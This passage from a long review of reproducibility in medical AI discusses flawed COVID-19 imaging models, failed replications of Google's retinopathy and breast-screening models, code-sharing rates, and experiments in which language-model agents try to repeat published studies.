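The last step in the table is pass/fail, unlike an adherence score. Roberts and colleagues chose eight items from CLAIM, the imaging checklist that Lans and colleagues used for bone scans, and made them mandatory for deep-learning papers because they considered them essential for reproducing a method. A paper that omitted any of the eight failed, however complete it was otherwise. On a percentage scale, a paper with seven of the eight items would score 87.5% and a paper with none would score 0%, but both would fail this step.

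Many of the 215 rejected papers came close to passing, with about 56 (26%) failing on one mandatory item and 49 on two. The other 110 failed on three or more. These counts imply that the 254 deep-learning papers reported, on average, between roughly half and three-quarters of the mandatory items. That would be a respectable adherence score, but only 37 papers (15%) passed.

| What the paper did not describe well enough | Rejected deep-learning papers (of 215) |
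|---|---|
| How the team selected its final model | 132 (61%) |
| How it pre-processed the images | 125 (58%) |
| How it trained the model, such as the learning rate | 105 (49%) |

Without the first detail, a reader cannot rule out that the model was tuned on the test images. The third detail covers settings that another team would otherwise have to guess, such as the learning rate. This setting controls how much the model changes after each batch of examples.

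In their discussion, Roberts and colleagues call inadequate description of pre-processing by far the most common reason for exclusion, although their counts put it second. They required papers only to describe any resizing, cropping and normalisation of the images before they reached the model. Many rejected papers could have met this requirement with another sentence or two. About half of the 254 papers met it, a far larger share than in Lans and colleagues' bone-imaging review, whose reviewers were probably stricter.

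Papers on traditional machine learning needed at least 6 of the 36 points on the Radiomic Quality Score, a scale for studies that compute features from scans, and had to meet a few basic requirements such as naming their data source. Because the threshold applies to the total score, strength in one area can make up for a gap in another. Twenty-four of the 68 papers (35%) passed. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the CLAIM requirements were harder to meet, so the two pass rates do not show that one kind of research is better documented than the other.

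### What was wrong with the papers that passed

The team assessed the 61 surviving studies with PROBAST, a risk-of-bias tool, and found a high risk in at least one domain for 54 of them, despite their good documentation. The other seven were unclear in at least one domain. The reviewers marked the predictors domain "unclear" whenever a neural network had learned its own features, so no such network could have been rated low risk in every domain. That rule affected 38 papers but does not explain any of the high-risk ratings.

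The images were a large part of the problem. Thirty-two of the 61 papers used public datasets, and anyone could upload images to many of these without proof that the patient had COVID-19. People then combined these collections and released them under new names, creating what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets". In one case, the compilers merged several collections without realising that one of them already contained another.

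A merged dataset can cause leakage even when a team tries to avoid it. If every image appears twice under different file names and a team randomly assigns 80% of the files to training, the copy of any test image has about an 80% chance of being in the training set. Splitting by patient would not help if the two copies carry different patient numbers. External validation can fail in the same way. One team reported 99% accuracy on a dataset it believed was external, but that dataset included both of the collections the team had used for training.

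In many studies, the people without COVID-19 also differed from the patients in ways unrelated to the disease. Sixteen of the 61 papers took their comparison group from a pneumonia dataset of children aged one to five, usually without mentioning the children's ages. The COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, so a model could score well by distinguishing children from adults.

Images of sick and well people also often came from different hospitals, with different scanners and labels. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment by Maguolo and Nanni, who removed the lungs from X-rays and trained a model on what was left. The model identified which collection an image came from with an AUC of at least 0.92 and predicted COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68. Researchers could rarely check for such effects, because many public images were compressed copies without the original file's record of the scanner.

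A patient's position can also mislead a model. Hospitals often X-ray very ill patients lying down and others standing up. In *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (MIT Technology Review, 2021), Derek Driggs, second author of the imaging review, describes how a model his own group trained learned to predict severe disease from the patient's position. Other models relied on the typeface that certain hospitals used to label their scans.

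The test sets were often tiny. One X-ray model was tested on only eight COVID-19 images, and even if a model classified all eight correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 68% to 100%. Only 13 of the 61 papers attempted external validation, including the one that reused its training data. Of the 37 deep-learning papers, 26 did not report the demographics of their training and test groups, and 23 gave no confidence intervals for performance.

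Roberts and colleagues found no paper that combined a reproducible description, sound methods and enough external validation. They judged that none of the models was a likely candidate for clinical use in its current form.

The University of Cambridge announced that none of more than 300 models was suitable, and MIT Technology Review gave the number as 415, but the team assessed only 61 papers in detail. It wrote that rejection at the documentation stage was not a judgement on a paper's quality, so some of the 258 rejected papers may have described good models. A separate review led by the epidemiologist Laure Wynants, which MIT Technology Review also describes, provides better support for the broad claim. It covered 232 algorithms for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its severity and found none fit for clinical use, though two were promising enough to test further.

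### Whether the gate rejects sound work

Screening papers on their reporting can exclude a well-built model because its developers described their methods poorly. Roberts and colleagues concede that this probably happened in their review, since they excluded several papers they considered high-quality, from journals such as *Radiology* and *Cell*. Some excluded papers were preprints that their authors might later have completed.

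The team also ignored code, so a paper that linked to its pre-processing program but did not describe the pre-processing still failed. Roberts and colleagues wanted other researchers to be able to rebuild the method from the text, without the original program. A study could therefore fail even if its code and data reproduced the published figure exactly. If the 61 surviving papers are typical, a more generous rule would have helped few papers, since only 13 of the 61 published their code and seven included the trained model. Three more said that their code was public but gave no link, and the reviewers could not find it.

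The screening could also be too lenient. Thirteen papers passed without making clear how many images they had used, as did the studies with children as controls. The problems that screening catches depend on which items the reviewers make mandatory.

One argument for the gate is that a hospital cannot safely adopt a model that nobody has described. Engineers rebuilding the model need to know how to crop and rescale the images, and a wrong guess could change its accuracy without anyone noticing. Doctors need to know how the developers chose the model before they can believe the published accuracy. Wrongly rejecting a good model is also a less serious mistake than accepting a bad one, because developers can add the missing paragraph to their paper, while a bad model can harm patients.

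As Andaur Navarro and colleagues pointed out, missing descriptions also keep other researchers from testing a model. Hameed, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-research*, examined 98 radiology studies from 2013 to 2015 that built regression models and found that only 20 gave the model's equation.

Some hospitals used COVID-19 tools without this information. Wynants told MIT Technology Review that she had asked a company about the algorithms it was selling and got no answer. She then found several published models by researchers tied to the company, all at high risk of bias, but could not tell which, if any, the company had used in its product. Some doctors told her they were not allowed to name the software they used.

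Researchers can test a model without knowing how it works. Jungmann, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Commercial AI solutions in detecting COVID-19 pneumonia in chest CT*, sent 500 scans, 50 of them from patients with COVID-19, to four companies whose tools were still in development. The researchers did not know what data the companies had trained on. The tools had AUCs from 0.54 to 0.79 and specificities from 31% to 80%, while two radiologists reached specificities of 88% and 92%. The most sensitive tool detected 46 of the 48 cases with visible signs but raised 171 false alarms.

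A test like this can be enough to reject a tool. It is a weaker basis for adopting one, because a buyer who does not know the training data cannot predict which patients the tool will get wrong. The reply to the objection therefore holds for decisions about adoption. But the gate is an unreliable way to estimate how many good models researchers had built, and ignoring published code made it less reliable.

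### How such models performed later

*A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2021) describes an X-ray model that ran live in 12 Minnesota hospitals from November 2020. The researchers had trained it mainly on 38,508 X-rays from the same hospital group, plus some public images. They tested it on several groups of patients before and after the launch.

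| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Public collections | Above 0.95 |
| Same hospital group, July 2020 | 0.80 |
| Indiana University | 0.76 |
| Emory University | 0.72 |
| Live use in the 12 hospitals | 0.70 |

Sun and colleagues call the first figure unrealistic. The public COVID-19 images came from Spain and an international collection, while the images without COVID-19 came from two older American collections, so the model could have sorted them by source. The live test was harder than the others in one respect, because it excluded patients already known to have COVID-19.

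Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, tested whether ten of the published designs could work when trained on properly sourced images. They retrained each one on 20,515 X-ray examinations from 25 British hospitals, using PCR results as the reference standard. Because the study did not use any of the models as published, it was not an external validation of the originals.

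At a hospital group in Leeds that had supplied none of the training images, the ten models had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.78. Harkness and colleagues consider the best of them comparable to radiologists, who had an AUC of 0.71 in another study, though on different patients. The top model detected 65% of the COVID-19 cases in Leeds, but only about a third of its positive results were correct. Its AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.88 when the researchers excluded Leeds patients with other kinds of pneumonia. Healthy controls could inflate the heart-sound model's measured performance in the same way.

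Results were worse on 852 X-rays from a hospital in Granada, Spain. The best model missed 33% of severe cases, 70% of moderate ones and 94% of mild ones. It also missed nearly all of the 76 infected patients whose X-rays looked normal to radiologists, as expected if the images contained no sign of the disease. Harkness and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 throughout, and a lower one would have caught more cases. The Spanish hospital also defined a positive image differently, which may explain part of the decline.

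A model's performance can fall even when the hospital stays the same. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 X-ray model on two sets of patients from one institution, with data collected over overlapping periods. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second.

Researchers are still building these models from public images. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (2026) describes one that sorts X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other viral pneumonia. Its developers tested it on patients from an independent hospital and checked its calibration, which few teams did in 2020. The model performed worse on these patients, and the developers propose using it to prioritise cases, not to diagnose them. They want studies that follow new patients at several hospitals before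 anyone uses it in routine care.

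## Two Google screening models published without their code

Roberts and colleagues judged from the text of COVID-19 papers whether another team could rebuild the models, whereas a Norwegian group tried to rebuild a much-cited model for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google had described the model in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2016 without releasing its code or training images. The rebuilt version was clearly less accurate. Google also withheld the code of a breast-screening model that it described in *Nature* in 2020, and other researchers objected in the same journal.

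### Rebuilding the retinopathy model

Gulshan's team trained its model to flag referable retinopathy, meaning disease serious enough for referral to a specialist. The model had an AUC of 0.991 on images from EyePACS, an American screening network, and 0.990 on Messidor-2, a public collection of 1,748 images.

Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019), in *Reproduction study using public data*, wrote their own program from the published description and trained it on other EyePACS photographs, which anyone could download from Kaggle. They chose this Google model partly because its developers had described the method in detail. They call their work a reproduction, but under Albertoni and colleagues' recommended definitions it is an attempted replication, because both the program and the training images were new.

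| | Gulshan and colleagues, 2016 | Voets and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Images for training and tuning | 118,419 private images from EyePACS and three Indian eye hospitals | 57,146 public EyePACS images |
| Retinopathy grades | Several ophthalmologists per image | One grade per image, supplied with the data |
| Image quality | Graded by ophthalmologists | Graded by Voets, who is not an ophthalmologist |
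| Swelling of the central retina (macular oedema) | Part of the definition of referable disease | Left out, because many images had no grade for it |
| Pre-processing | Eye centred, image resized to 299 × 299 pixels | The same, with pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1 |
| Network | A forerunner of Inception-v3, a standard image network; average of ten copies | Inception-v3; average of ten copies |
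| Grades for Messidor-2 | One per image | One per patient, taken from the worse eye |

The rebuilt model had an AUC of 0.951 on EyePACS images held back from training and 0.853 on Messidor-2. Given one EyePACS image with referable disease and one without, it ranked them in the wrong order 4.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the original model, which had an AUC of 0.991. If a clinic screened 1,000 people with diabetes, 80 of whom had referable disease, the original model's EyePACS results imply that it would miss 2 cases and raise 61 false alarms at the cut-off meant for screening. The rebuilt model would miss about 8 cases and raise 141 false alarms, or 15 and 265 at its Messidor-2 accuracy.

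### How much the published settings explain

The *JAMA* paper omitted most of the training settings. In October 2017, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues listed them in an appendix to *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, including the learning rate, the batch size and the limits of the random changes to brightness, colour and contrast. These settings are for a near copy of the model. They note three differences from the original: a slightly newer network, a different optimiser (the rule that adjusts the network after each batch) and a fixed order for the image changes instead of a random one.

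Voets's team had started before the list appeared. Its results improved over several versions:

| Version | AUC, EyePACS images | AUC, Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| After a change to pre-processing | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Preprint, 2018 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Journal paper, 2019 | 0.951 | 0.853 |
| Original model, on its own EyePACS images | 0.991 | 0.990 |

The first two rows come from a master's thesis, *Deep Learning* (Voets, 2018). The team had already retrained its networks with Google's published settings by the 2018 preprint, so those settings cannot explain the later rise from 0.94 to 0.951 and from 0.80 to 0.853. The test data may also have changed, since the team got Messidor-2 from another distributor for the journal paper after the original one stopped offering it.

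The cause of the much larger jump, from 0.74 to 0.94, is less clear. Voets's thesis attributes it to slight changes in pre-processing. In 2019 the team wrote that its results had "improved considerably" after Google released the settings, and concluded that a method's description is incomplete without them. Both changes may have contributed, and the published figures do not separate their effects.

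Gulshan's team had not reported how it normalised pixel values during pre-processing, so Voets's team tried three methods for the preprint. At the screening cut-off, the best gave a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 84% on EyePACS images, and the worst gave 83% and 73%. Voets's team kept the best method and assumed that Google had used it. This was a guess, though a sensible one, partly because the network's earlier training on everyday photographs had used the same scale.

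The preprint lists other details that were still missing after 2017: how long the original networks trained, which settings determined when training stopped, and how the model treated images too poor to grade. Voets's team stopped training when the AUC on its tuning images had not risen by at least 0.01 for ten passes through the data. Google's team may have stopped earlier or later.

### Different images or different grades

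Voets and colleagues thought that different images and fewer grades per image probably caused most of the gap, but said that either team might have made an error. They doubted that having fewer images mattered much, because Gulshan's team had found that accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 images.

Google's researchers suggested privately that a network trained only on the Kaggle images might have adapted too closely to the cameras and patients in that collection. Their earlier experiments had shown that this could change the AUC by about 10%. However, Rakhlin (2017) also trained on the Kaggle images and reached an AUC of 0.97 on Messidor-2. At a specificity of 71%, its sensitivity was 99%, compared with 82% for the Voets model. The public images were therefore good enough to train a much better model, although Rakhlin may have used a different network and a different way of scoring patients.

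The Messidor-2 grades are a more likely culprit. Voets's team had one grade per patient, taken from the worse eye, so a healthy eye could carry the label "diseased". A model that correctly cleared that eye would lose marks. If a share *q* of the images labelled as diseased show healthy eyes, and the model scores these like any other healthy eye, then

measured AUC = (1 − q) × true AUC + q × 0.5

If 40% of the patients with referable disease had it in only one eye, *q* would be 20%, and a model with a true AUC of 0.951 would appear to have an AUC of 0.861. That would explain most of the difference between the team's two test sets. The real effect is probably smaller, because the better eye of a diseased patient often has mild disease and would score higher than a healthy eye. Google has since published consensus grades for Messidor-2, and Voets and colleagues have published their code, so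 other researchers could measure the effect by rescoring the rebuilt model.

Using only one grade per image can also lower the measured accuracy on the EyePACS images. Krause and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,813 images separately and then agree on a final grade for each. The specialists agreed that 210 images showed moderate or worse retinopathy, but each had missed between 18% and 26% of these when grading alone.

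An AUC of 0.951 against single grades could understate how good a model is, because individual graders make mistakes. One of the specialists had a sensitivity of 74.6% and a specificity of 99.1% against the consensus, which means they labelled 157 of the 210 diseased images correctly and about 14 others as diseased by mistake. Tested against that specialist's labels, a perfect model that gave every diseased eye the same high score and every other eye the same low score would have an AUC of only 0.94. A real model's AUC would fall less, since specialists mostly disagree about borderline eyes and a real model would give these intermediate scores. Nobody knows how accurate the Kaggle graders were.

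Krause and colleagues also tested their near copy of the original model on new EyePACS images. Its AUC was 0.952 with the specialists' majority vote as the reference standard and 0.942 with the final consensus. These figures are almost the same as the Norwegian team's 0.951, though Google had its own data and engineers. The test differed from the 2016 one because it covered retinopathy without macular oedema and used different graders. Even so, it suggests that the 0.99 depended considerably on how Google defined and graded the disease in 2016.

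Small input images limited both versions. Microaneurysms, the tiny bulges in blood vessels that are often the earliest sign of retinopathy, cover one pixel or less in a 299-pixel image. When Krause and colleagues enlarged the input to 779 pixels, the AUC against the consensus rose from 0.942 to 0.960. With more training data and other improvements, it reached 0.986.

The failed replication is therefore weak evidence against the original model. Voets and colleagues do not think it invalidates the main findings, and other groups had already built accurate retinopathy detectors, including IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2018. But even with a detailed description, the settings published later and help from the original team, Voets and colleagues could not recover the result with public data. Without Google's code or images, they could not tell which difference between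 the two studies caused the failure.

### The dispute over the breast-screening model

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2020) describes a Google system that reads mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. The paper compares the system's decisions with those radiologists had made in routine screening in the United States and Britain. Per 1,000 women without cancer, the system raised 57 fewer false alarms in the American data and 12 fewer in the British data. It also missed fewer cancers.

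McKinney's team did not release the training code, because it had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware". They maintained that the supplementary methods were detailed enough for others to replicate the work with public software.

Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, checked that claim. The system combines three networks that assess individual lesions, whole breasts and the complete case. The critics looked up the basic training settings of each:

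| Network | Settings the paper gave | Settings missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Optimiser (gradient descent with momentum); batch size (4) | Learning rate and how it changed during training; size of the momentum; length of training |
| Breast | Learning rate (0.0001) and how it changed during training; optimiser (Adam); length of training (120,000 epochs) | Batch size (unclear) |
| Case | Batch size (2) | Learning rate and how it changed during training; optimiser; length of training |

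Of the 16 settings that apply, seven are given, eight are missing and one is unclear. Even a given value can be ambiguous. The 120,000 given as epochs is probably the number of single batches, since an epoch is one pass through all the training data and no team would go through so many mammograms 120,000 times. McKinney's team had also left out the settings for augmentation, the random alteration of training images.

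In a reply printed with the critique, McKinney's team thanked the critics for pointing out the omissions and supplied the missing settings in an addendum. This largely settled the complaint about the text within ten months of the paper's publication, but the two sides still disagreed about the code, the trained model and the data.

### Code, weights and patient privacy

The critics' best argument is that only the code fully describes a model like this. Written summaries leave out choices their authors consider trivial, and small details of a program can change its results. The retinopathy case supports this argument, because the Norwegian team had to guess one such detail, how Google scaled pixel values. Haibe-Kains and colleagues argued that dependence on internal tools did not justify withholding everything. They suggested that Google could publish code that outsiders could read even if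 they could not run it, along with a small artificial example showing how to process new images.

They also asked for the weights, the millions of numbers a network has learned. With the weights, another hospital can test the finished model on its own patients without repeating the training. This is called external validation, and neither a perfect methods section nor the training code alone makes it possible. Researchers in South Australia tested a mammogram model from New York University on local women with and without confirmed lesions, first using the model unchanged and then after retraining it.

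Google gave safety and privacy as its reasons for not releasing the weights. McKinney's team pointed out that regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, so an unrestricted release could lead people to use it on patients without oversight, when nobody had settled who would be liable for mistakes. Trained weights can also reveal information about the people in the training data. Haibe-Kains and colleagues had already recommended addressing this privacy concern with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what the model can reveal about any one person. The noise usually reduces accuracy somewhat, which matters in cancer screening.

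McKinney's team also responded well to the criticism about data. The larger of their two sets of images, from Britain, came from the OPTIMAM database, which Google helped to fund. Any researcher can apply to use it, and another group had already published results from it. The American images belonged to a hospital system whose ethics board had approved sharing them only with Google. Google could not release data it did not own, and the critics accepted that privacy rules restrict sharing. They proposed that teams unable to share their data release the model's prediction and the true diagnosis for each patient, or let a few independent investigators inspect the data.

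Releasing the models' predictions would be an easy compromise. With one column of predictions and one of true outcomes, anyone could recompute the sensitivity, specificity, AUC and confidence intervals, or check calibration, without access to the mammograms. This would not expose leakage, since a model trained on the test patients would also produce excellent predictions.

Google had a weaker argument for withholding its code than for withholding its data, because a training program need not contain any patient data. McKinney's team wrote that most of the work used public components, including some that Google had released. They described the rest as "of scant scientific value" because it mainly handled data input and coordinated the company's computers. But programs often crop, rescale and normalise images in the code that loads them. Preprocessing can change a model's accuracy considerably,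 as Del Pup and colleagues found with EEG recordings.

McKinney's team also argued that proficient researchers could learn from the text and build on it. That is true of the general approach, which may be all that a researcher designing a new model needs, but the text does not let anyone check the published accuracy. Rebuilding a model from a description takes skilled people a long time, although AI agents have begun to do some of this work. If the rebuilt model fails to match the published accuracy, researchers face the same uncertainty that Voets's team did.

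McKinney's team also made a commercial argument, writing that developing medical technology must remain "a sustainable venture" and comparing software with drugs and medical hardware. Companies selling those products do keep much of their know-how private, but regulators see the details that competitors and journal readers do not. Everyone who signed the reply worked for Google and owned its stock, and some of the critics had financial ties to other medical AI companies.

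| What a team shares | What outsiders can then do | Retinopathy model | Breast-screening model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full written method | Write their own version | Most settings after a year | Missing settings after ten months |
| Training code | Read every step; retrain on other data | No | Only public components |
| Training data | Rebuild the model from the same patients | No | British images on application |
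| Weights | Test the finished model on new patients | No | No |

### Later tests of the two systems

*Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) tested a version of Google's retinopathy software on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, with an international panel of specialists setting the reference standard. The software detected 97% of referable cases, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 96% against 98%, which means about two more false alarms per 100 people without referable disease.

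Google researchers took part in the Thai study, so it is an external validation but not an independent one. It also does not confirm the 0.99 from 2016, because the company had since changed the model. Someone deciding whether to use the software would still learn more from the Thai study than from a successful rerun of the 2016 code on the 2016 images.

In one larger test, researchers ran version 1.2 of the breast-screening system on 115,973 mammograms from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service and followed the women for 39 months. The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each case. Both figures look low because they include cancers that appeared well after the screening visit. The detection rate rose from 7.54 to 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women. Specificity fell from 95.2% to 94.3%, within the margin the researchers had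 set in advance for calling the system no worse than the first reader.

Comparing the software with one reader makes it look somewhat better than it would against British screening, which uses two readers and settles disagreements between them. The researchers also ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it influence care. This tests whether the system works with a clinic's equipment, but not whether patients benefit.

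The software in such trials can differ from the version in the original paper. One later study dropped the breast network to simplify installation and trained the system on cancers diagnosed within 15 months of screening, a different definition from the one in *Nature*. Because the weights are private, testing any version requires Google's cooperation. Such trials can give hospitals good evidence about the current product, but outsiders still cannot check the 2020 result.

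### How often researchers share code and data

Google's decisions not to publish the code were typical of medical imaging research at the time. *Reproducibility of Deep Learning Algorithms Developed for Medical Imaging Analysis* reviewed 80 papers published in the *Journal of Digital Imaging* from January 2020 to January 2022 and found public code for four of them (5%, 95% confidence interval 2% to 12%), though its abstract gives the number as five papers. The reviewers cite a similarly low rate for another radiology journal, where 24 of 218 studies (11%) shared code with enough documentation to reproduce the work.

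The same 80 papers did better on written details. More than half reported the learning rate, the optimiser and the length of training, the kind of settings that Haibe-Kains and colleagues had found missing from the breast-screening paper. The least reported items included the method of setting the network's starting values, any pre-processing that differed when the finished model was in use, and the random seed or patient list behind the data split, which another team would need to recreate the same test set.

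Thirty-five of the 80 papers (44%) used public data, which makes it easier to compare methods but does not guarantee that anyone can test a model elsewhere. Only five papers included an external validation.

Code sharing has increased slowly since then, reaching about one in six of the 2025 papers in Sounack and colleagues' review of clinical prediction models. A link to code often gives a second team only part of what it needs. Only about 140 of the 3,967 papers in that review, or 3.5%, had both code and at least a sample of data in one place. A few more teams will have used data that is public elsewhere, but Wu and colleagues found a similar shortage in health AI overall.

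Haibe-Kains and colleagues point to genomics as a field that has solved this problem. Its researchers also work with sensitive data and complicated programs, but they have shared both for decades because the guidelines are detailed and journals enforce them.

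## AI agents that try to repeat published Alzheimer's studies

Repeating a published study by hand is slow. The five teams in *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* needed several hundred person-hours to repeat published trial analyses. Researchers have therefore begun to give the job to language-model agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs code, then uses the output to choose the next step. The agent receives a paper and its data, and the researchers count how many of the published findings it can repeat. The agent usually writes its own analysis, so the exercise is closer to replication than to rerunning the original code.

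### Five studies from one database

Dobbins, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-based agents for automated research reproducibility*, used records from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center, which collects test scores, diagnoses and other clinical data from 35 American research centres. The database covers more than 40,000 people. They began with 328 papers that cite the description of the database's current version and kept the 101 with at least ten citations. They dropped papers that were not clinical research, also used other data or needed more than the basic clinical file. Five papers remained, and as far as they knew, none had public code.

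All five studies are conventional statistical analyses, and none built a machine-learning model for diagnosis. Only one is mainly about diagnosis. It examined whether interviews lead clinicians to diagnose mild cognitive impairment differently in Black and White people. The experiment therefore tests whether agents can follow the methods section of a medical paper, which is only part of what rebuilding a diagnostic model requires.

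The agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One planned the work, one wrote Python code, one advised on the science and one criticised the plan, while a manager chose which should act next. The agents received each paper's abstract and methods section without tables or figures, plus a list of 15 to 30 relevant database columns that the researchers had picked. When the agents tried to stop early, the researchers told them to attempt the remaining findings.

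### What counted as a match

The researchers took 35 findings from the five abstracts. A mean, median or percentage counted as repeated if the agents came within 1 of the published value. A yes-or-no statement, such as "Hispanic patients were more likely to be single", counted if the agents reached the same answer. The agents repeated 25 of the 35 findings (71%). The paper's abstract reports 53.2%, the average of the five studies' separate rates. The average is lower because 16 of the 35 findings came from one study, and the agents repeated all of them.

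The published results table merges some findings across ethnic groups. Separating them gives this breakdown:

| Subject of the study | Yes-or-no findings repeated | Numbers repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Low test scores as a sign of early decline | None to repeat | 0 of 3 |
| Mood symptoms in Alzheimer's disease | 1 of 1 | 0 of 4 |
| Ethnic differences in Lewy body disease, another cause of dementia | 13 of 13 | 3 of 3 |
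| Racial differences in diagnosing mild impairment | 5 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Measuring change in test scores | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| All five | 22 of 22 | 3 of 13 |

The agents matched every yes-or-no finding but hardly any of the numbers. In the study of mild impairment, 71.6% of White and 57.9% of Black participants met a stricter, test-based definition of the condition. The agents got 48.9% and 41.3%. Both percentages were far off, but the agents still earned a point for finding the higher percentage among White participants, which they would do about half the time by guessing.

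The scoring was sometimes too strict as well. The study of mood symptoms reported a p-value of 0.71 for a change in how symptoms were connected, and the agents got 0.42. Neither value is statistically significant, but the totals imply that the agents' result was counted as a miss.

### Why the agents missed

The agents did not use exactly the published statistical methods in any of the five studies. Dobbins and colleagues compared 14 methods and judged the agents' version acceptable for eight, mostly standard tests. The agents tended to skip specialised methods or replace them with simpler ones. Their code crashed in 26 of 55 runs, often because of a wrong column name, but they always fixed it, so programming errors probably explain few of the misses.

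Dobbins and colleagues suggest that the agents left out adjustments for age, sex and education because some papers cite earlier publications for such details. That explanation does not fit the study of mild impairment, for which they print the full prompt. The prompt's methods section states that the researchers adjusted each test score for age, sex, education and race, so the agents had this information but did not use it.

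The experiment itself caused another failure in the same study. The original analysis used 12 test scores and the agents used six, which Dobbins and colleagues count against them. But the prompt listed only seven test scores, and the instructions were to ignore any analysis whose columns the agents did not know. The list also lacked the digit-span test, the study's measure of attention, yet the agents got credit for repeating a finding about attention.

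### Twenty cancer-registry papers

In October 2026, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues reported a much larger test with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*. They used SEER, the US government's cancer registry, and chose 20 papers on how often cancers occur and how long patients survive. These are not diagnostic studies either. The researchers gave the agent each full paper, about five million case records, population tables and 40 manuals and reference pages.

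The researchers split the papers into 2,190 claims, each a single number or statement. A number counted as repeated if it was within 5% of the published value. The agent repeated 77.4% of the claims and came close on another 3.5%. The share repeated ranged from 53% to 99.5% across papers. With a tolerance of 1%, the share of numerical claims repeated would fall from 77% to 58%.

A language model then sorted the 420 failed claims by cause, and the researchers reviewed its diagnoses against the saved evidence.

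| Cause of failure | Claims |
|---|---|
| Data no longer available | 212 |
| Data changed since publication, such as revised records | 39 |
| Analysis not described precisely enough | 47 |
| Original software unavailable, so the agent approximated it | 28 |
| Agent's mistake | 48 |
| Suspected grading mistake | 20 |
| Unknown | 26 |

An agent makes a mistake when it departs from the reported method, for example by selecting the wrong patients. The description is at fault if the paper and manuals allow more than one analysis. This distinction is sensible, but a language model made the first judgement and might treat a detail as missing from a paper when the model had overlooked it.

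Missing data caused half the failures, even though the researchers had chosen papers to avoid the problem. In 2022 the registry dropped Detroit from its new releases, so the researchers used only studies covered by an older file that still includes the city. Without the 212 claims with missing data, the agent's success rate would have been 86%.

Poor description explains only 47 failures, about 2% of all claims. That is surprisingly low given the checklist scores for prediction models, but a registry study can omit many details because the registry's manuals define its variables. The invented heart-sound study has no such manual, so readers can't look up what its paper omits.

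### What machine-learning papers leave out

Tests on machine-learning papers are closer to the problem of rebuilding a diagnostic model, although most of these papers are not about medicine. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, took 23 papers from a leading 2024 conference for which experts had already listed 8,921 requirements for reproducing the results. A language model checked each requirement against the paper's text. It rated 45.4% as fully specified, 50.2% as partly specified and 4.4% as absent. Missing settings, such as a learning rate, made up 26.2% of the gaps, and vague descriptions 21.9%. Another 13.4% were details the paper left to a cross-reference, the fault Dobbins and colleagues suspected in the Alzheimer's papers.

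Gaps like these matter less when the code is public. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could each repeat one central result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers that came with code, data and a trained model. For papers released without code, the best rate was 15%. The team left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so stronger agents would probably do better.

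An agent may fail to repeat a study even when the code is public. In *PaperDoctor*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026) had an agent try to rerun experiments from 40 papers in several sciences, all with public code and data. In 47% of cases the agent never ran a command, most often because the published files did not explain how to run the experiment. When it did run commands, it matched the published result in 49% of statistical analyses but only 11% of experiments that required training a model. Most diagnostic models need training, so the registry study's 77% is probably a poor guide to how many diagnostic results an agent could repeat.

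### What a failure means

An agent can fail to repeat a study because the paper is badly written, because the agent is weak or because the published result is wrong. One failed attempt cannot show which. Salunkhe and colleagues found that in 76 of their 400 attempts, the agent had followed the method faithfully and still got a different number. They could not tell the agent's mistakes from ordinary variation between training runs, because no person had repeated the same experiments on the same computers.

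Several independent attempts give more information than one. If the agents get many different answers, the paper's description probably allows many analyses, like the sentence about tremor power that fits 24 features. If one agent reproduces the published result and shows its work, the others made mistakes. If careful agents agree with each other but not with the paper, a person should look for an error in the paper or a change in the data.

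Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a public challenge in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to check 2,226 machine-learning papers in 19 days. They fully reproduced 266 papers. Independent attempts gave conflicting results for 242 papers, so relying on a single attempt for any of these could easily have led to the wrong verdict.

A successful replication also needs careful interpretation. If an Alzheimer's scan study leaked data by splitting its scans at the slice level, an agent that copied the split would probably reproduce the inflated accuracy.

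Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also had agents change the analysis one choice at a time. The agents flagged 55 of 579 fully repeated findings as possibly sensitive to such a choice. An expert on the team examined ten of the flagged findings and judged that nine did not seriously threaten the original conclusion and one needed more study. Agents are therefore useful for finding results to check, but most of their flags may be false alarms.

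### Recalled answers

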